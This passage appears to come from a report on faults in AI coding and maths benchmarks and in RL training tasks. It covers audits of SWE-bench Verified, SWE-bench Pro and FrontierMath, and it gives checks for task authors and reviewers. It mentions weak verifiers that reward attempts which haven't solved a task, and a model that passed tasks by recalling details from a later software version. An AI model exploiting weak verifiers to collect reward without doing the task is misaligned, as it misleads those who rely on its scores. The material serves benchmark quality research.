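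OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 tasks to remove the unfair ones. Three developers rated each task separately, and one severe rating was enough to exclude it. They flagged 38.3% of the tasks for underspecified statements and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions, and excluded 68.3% in total. The first two shares add up to 99.4%, so at least 31.1% of the tasks must have been flagged for both. At least four out of five tasks with underspecified statements therefore also had tests that might be unfair, as we would expect, because a test has to settle what the statement leaves open.

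One excluded task came from a user of scikit-learn, a machine learning library, who reported that the library ignored an option called "copy" and asked whether he was missing something. A model has to decide whether this is a bug or intended behavior. The project's programmers had decided to retire the option, and the test accepts only a solution that issues a warning about this in the exact words they had agreed on in a discussion that the model can't see.

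OpenAI chose 500 of the surviving tasks for SWE-bench Verified, keeping as many of the harder ones as it could and picking the rest at random. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 of these tasks, which OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked any fault they reported. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% had serious faults:

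- 35.5% had tests that insisted on details of one solution. In one, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the statement.
- 18.8% had tests for functions that the statement didn't ask for. In one, the original pull request had fixed three problems, but the statement describes only one of them.
- 5.1% had other faults.

These shares amount to about 82 tasks, all of which had passed the 2024 screening without a severe rating from any of the three developers. They make up 16% of the set, well above the 5 to 10% error rate that the research group Epoch AI once estimated, according to its page on *SWE-bench Verified*. The true share could be higher, because OpenAI audited only tasks that a model kept failing. OpenAI would have missed an ambiguous task if the model usually happened to interpret it as its author did.

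Some of the first reviewers of the 82 faulty tasks may have seen a problem and thought it unimportant, since they could give a task a mild rating that didn't exclude it. Most of these faults also aren't ambiguities in the strict sense. A statement that describes only one of three problems isn't open to a second reading, and even careful reading wouldn't reveal the other two. Still, the two audits suggest that failed attempts are a good place to look for faults. The February reviewers started with tasks that a capable model kept failing, and they found serious faults in more than half.

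Only the 18.8%, or 26 tasks, could be counted as having faulty statements, which is about a third of the faulty tasks. OpenAI called these "wide tests" in February. In its next audit it called the same category "underspecified prompts", which places the fault in the statement instead of the tests. Either name is fair, because an author could repair such a task by adding a sentence to the statement or by deleting a test.

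That next audit covered SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement. According to the forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, the benchmark's makers had tried to prevent unfair tests by adding a section of requirements to tasks, with details of the reference solution. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, withdrew the recommendation. An automated filter checked the statements, model attempts and tests for the 731 public tasks and flagged 286. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, classed 200 of these as broken (27.4% of the set), and engineers, five to a task, classed 249 as broken (34.1%). In two of OpenAI's four main categories of fault, the statement omits something the tests require or points the model toward the wrong behavior. OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks fall into either category.

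In one task, the statement specifies a format down to the individual space and gives examples with a single space, but the tests require two. So longer and more precise wording can still disagree with the verifier, much as Goodenough and Gerhart's longer specification created a new gap. According to the forum post, whose author audited 100 random tasks with the help of the model Claude, the extra requirements also often include details that no test checks.

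The third case is FrontierMath, a set of several hundred original problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people reviewed the results, Epoch AI released a second version in June. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, or 42% of the original 350. Epoch AI doesn't state how many of the errors were in the statements and how many in the answers. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical" and reports that models scored higher on the new version, though their ranking stayed similar. So some problems that had looked too hard for the models must have been faulty.

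| | Earlier review | Later audit | Faults in the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Three developers per task | 59.4% of 138 often-failed tasks | 18.8% of the 138, if unrequested functions count |
| SWE-bench Pro | Added requirements section | 27.4% or 34.1% of 731 tasks | No count |
| FrontierMath | Expert mathematicians | 42% of 350 problems | No count |

In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) examined 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks using Claude Opus 4.7, which flagged major faults in 25.7% of them. In mathematics, 65% of the major faults were in the instructions, and in science 69%. Problems in these fields usually have one short answer that a program can check, so less can go wrong in the grading. Their example of an instruction fault is a task with the instruction "sort the records" whose test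 accepts only descending order by a second field not named in the instruction.

Wang and colleagues argue that such faults arise because experts take the context for granted, which makes them the least likely people to state their assumptions. This fits the research on writers, but their audit counts faults and doesn't test the explanation. The counts are also uncertain. People who checked 56 of the major faults fully confirmed 73% and at least partly confirmed 91%. The auditing model also found major faults in more tasks when it could see recorded attempts as well as the task itself.

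### Evidence about training tasks themselves

There is little direct evidence about training tasks. Yao and colleagues write that the principles behind the training environments of leading AI agents remain largely undisclosed. Developers of open models have published the closest thing to guidance. In *K2-Horizon*, a judge program inspects a model's attempts and decides whether the task is worth training on. *CodeMidas* also uses attempts to filter tasks before training. A judge like the one in *K2-Horizon* could detect a cluster of identical wrong answers if it were instructed to look for one.

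Yao and colleagues had GPT-5.4 audit three public collections of training tasks for models that work by typing commands into a computer. GPT-5.4 looked at each task's instruction, verifier and environment and chose one of eight verdicts. One verdict, "ambiguous instruction", applies when two equally reasonable interpretations lead to different outputs and the verifier accepts only one. This is close to the fault in the shop task.

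| Collection | Clean | Verifier too weak | Instruction and verifier disagree | Left for all other verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMax | 35.8% | 40.4% | – | 23.8% |
| TermiGen | 10.1% | 51.4% | 19.6% | 18.9% |
| TerminalTraj | 3.3% | 67.2% | – | 29.5% |

A weak verifier is the opposite problem, since it rewards attempts that haven't solved the task. GPT-5.4 gave each task one verdict, for its main fault, so the last column is an upper limit on how many tasks it labeled ambiguous. For TMax and TerminalTraj, the column also includes disagreements between instruction and verifier. A task with both an ambiguous instruction and a weak verifier may have been counted only under weak verifiers.

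The "clean" labels are doubtful too. A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged 120 of the TMax tasks without knowing the first model's verdicts. It agreed on 94 of the 105 tasks labeled faulty, but on only 6 of the 15 labeled clean. Fifteen is a small sample, but the pattern matches what we know of human reviewers, who are more reliable when they report a problem than when they report none. Both models could also see the verifier when they judged the instruction. We don't know whether this leads a model to adopt the verifier's reading, as it may lead a person to do.

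The order of questions may also matter in automated audits. The six-step audit in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) checks the reference program in its second step and looks for underspecified requirements in its fourth, after the auditing model has worked through the author's interpretation.

Yao and colleagues trained on the roughly 3,500 TMax tasks that passed their filters, fewer than 30% of the original set. The average improvement from reinforcement learning was 106% larger on one benchmark and 30% larger on another. This supports selecting tasks carefully, but it is weak evidence about ambiguity, because most of the faulty tasks had weak verifiers. Their training also penalized repetitive behavior, which may account for part of the gain.

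### What carries over from requirements research

The findings about individual readers and writers should carry over best to reinforcement learning tasks. A task author who rereads her own statement is in the same position as any other writer, and a reviewer who only asks himself whether it is clear will miss much of the ambiguity he would find by working out an answer. Specific rates, such as the 35% of passages that two annotators read differently, may not apply, because a typical task statement could be shorter, simpler or full of technical conventions that leave less room for disagreement.

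The reassuring results from industry are the least likely to carry over to reinforcement learning tasks. Project teams apparently converged on one reading because they talked constantly and knew the business, and a model that reads a statement alone has neither advantage. OpenAI says the faults in SWE-bench Pro arose partly because people wrote the original reports for collaborators, who cleared things up in long exchanges. A contractor and a customer can also agree that a misunderstanding was reasonable, but a verifier rejects an answer of 1.2 even if the query behind it was sensible.

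A model in training is in a similar position to the Tamagotchi teams that couldn't question the customer, which misread more of the ambiguities. It can partly make up for the lack of shared norms by drawing on the large amount of text it has learned from and by studying the code around the task. OpenAI gave its auditing agents access to each project's code because nearby code often settles what a statement leaves open. The model has much less to go on when it gets only a bare statement like the one about the shop.

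Task authors have one advantage over requirements engineers, who may struggle to get three people to interpret a document. A task author can collect a hundred attempts at a task statement and compare the answers.

### Checks for authors and reviewers

Before writing the solution, the author should write down the expected output for a few inputs, including some unusual ones, and ask a colleague who has seen only the statement to do the same. For the shop, the inputs should include a month in which some customers ordered nothing, because the readings give the same output when everybody ordered. If 60% of readers interpret a statement one way and 40% another, three independent readers will disagree about 72% of the time, by the formula for comparing readings.

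She should then go through the verifier and, for each thing it checks, find the words in the statement that require it. She would find none for the function name `get_annotation` or the exact text of the scikit-learn warning. When the words are missing, she can add them or loosen the test. Loosening is often better, because listing every detail of the reference solution in the statement shows the model how to solve the task.

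If the task states a requirement in words that allow two readings and the difference matters, she can write "divide by the number of customers who placed at least one order that month." If the difference doesn't matter, she can test only months in which every customer ordered, so that both readings give the same answer and training rewards both.

The reviewer's work depends on doing things in the right order:

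1. Read the statement alone, without an introduction from the author.
2. Write down the answer, or at least the expected output for two or three inputs.
3. Open the reference solution and the verifier, and compare them with what you wrote.
4. Look at a sample of failed attempts, grouped by their answers.
5. Look at some successful attempts too.

A reviewer who has already seen the solution can't do the first two steps properly, so someone else should review that task. Step 2 takes longer for a task that needs hours of programming, but the reviewer can still write down what a correct program should produce. If many attempts fail with the same answer in step 4, the reviewer should reread the statement to see whether that answer is a fair reading of it. If it is, the task needs new wording, even if only a minority of attempts gave that answer. The reviewer should also reread the statement of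 any task that no attempt solves before discarding it as too hard, since the model may have settled on a reading the author didn't intend every time.

Reading successful attempts can show that a model passed for the wrong reason. In its February audit, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors had considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task statement didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. A reviewer who looked only at the pass rate would have taken that success as a sign that the statement was clear enough.
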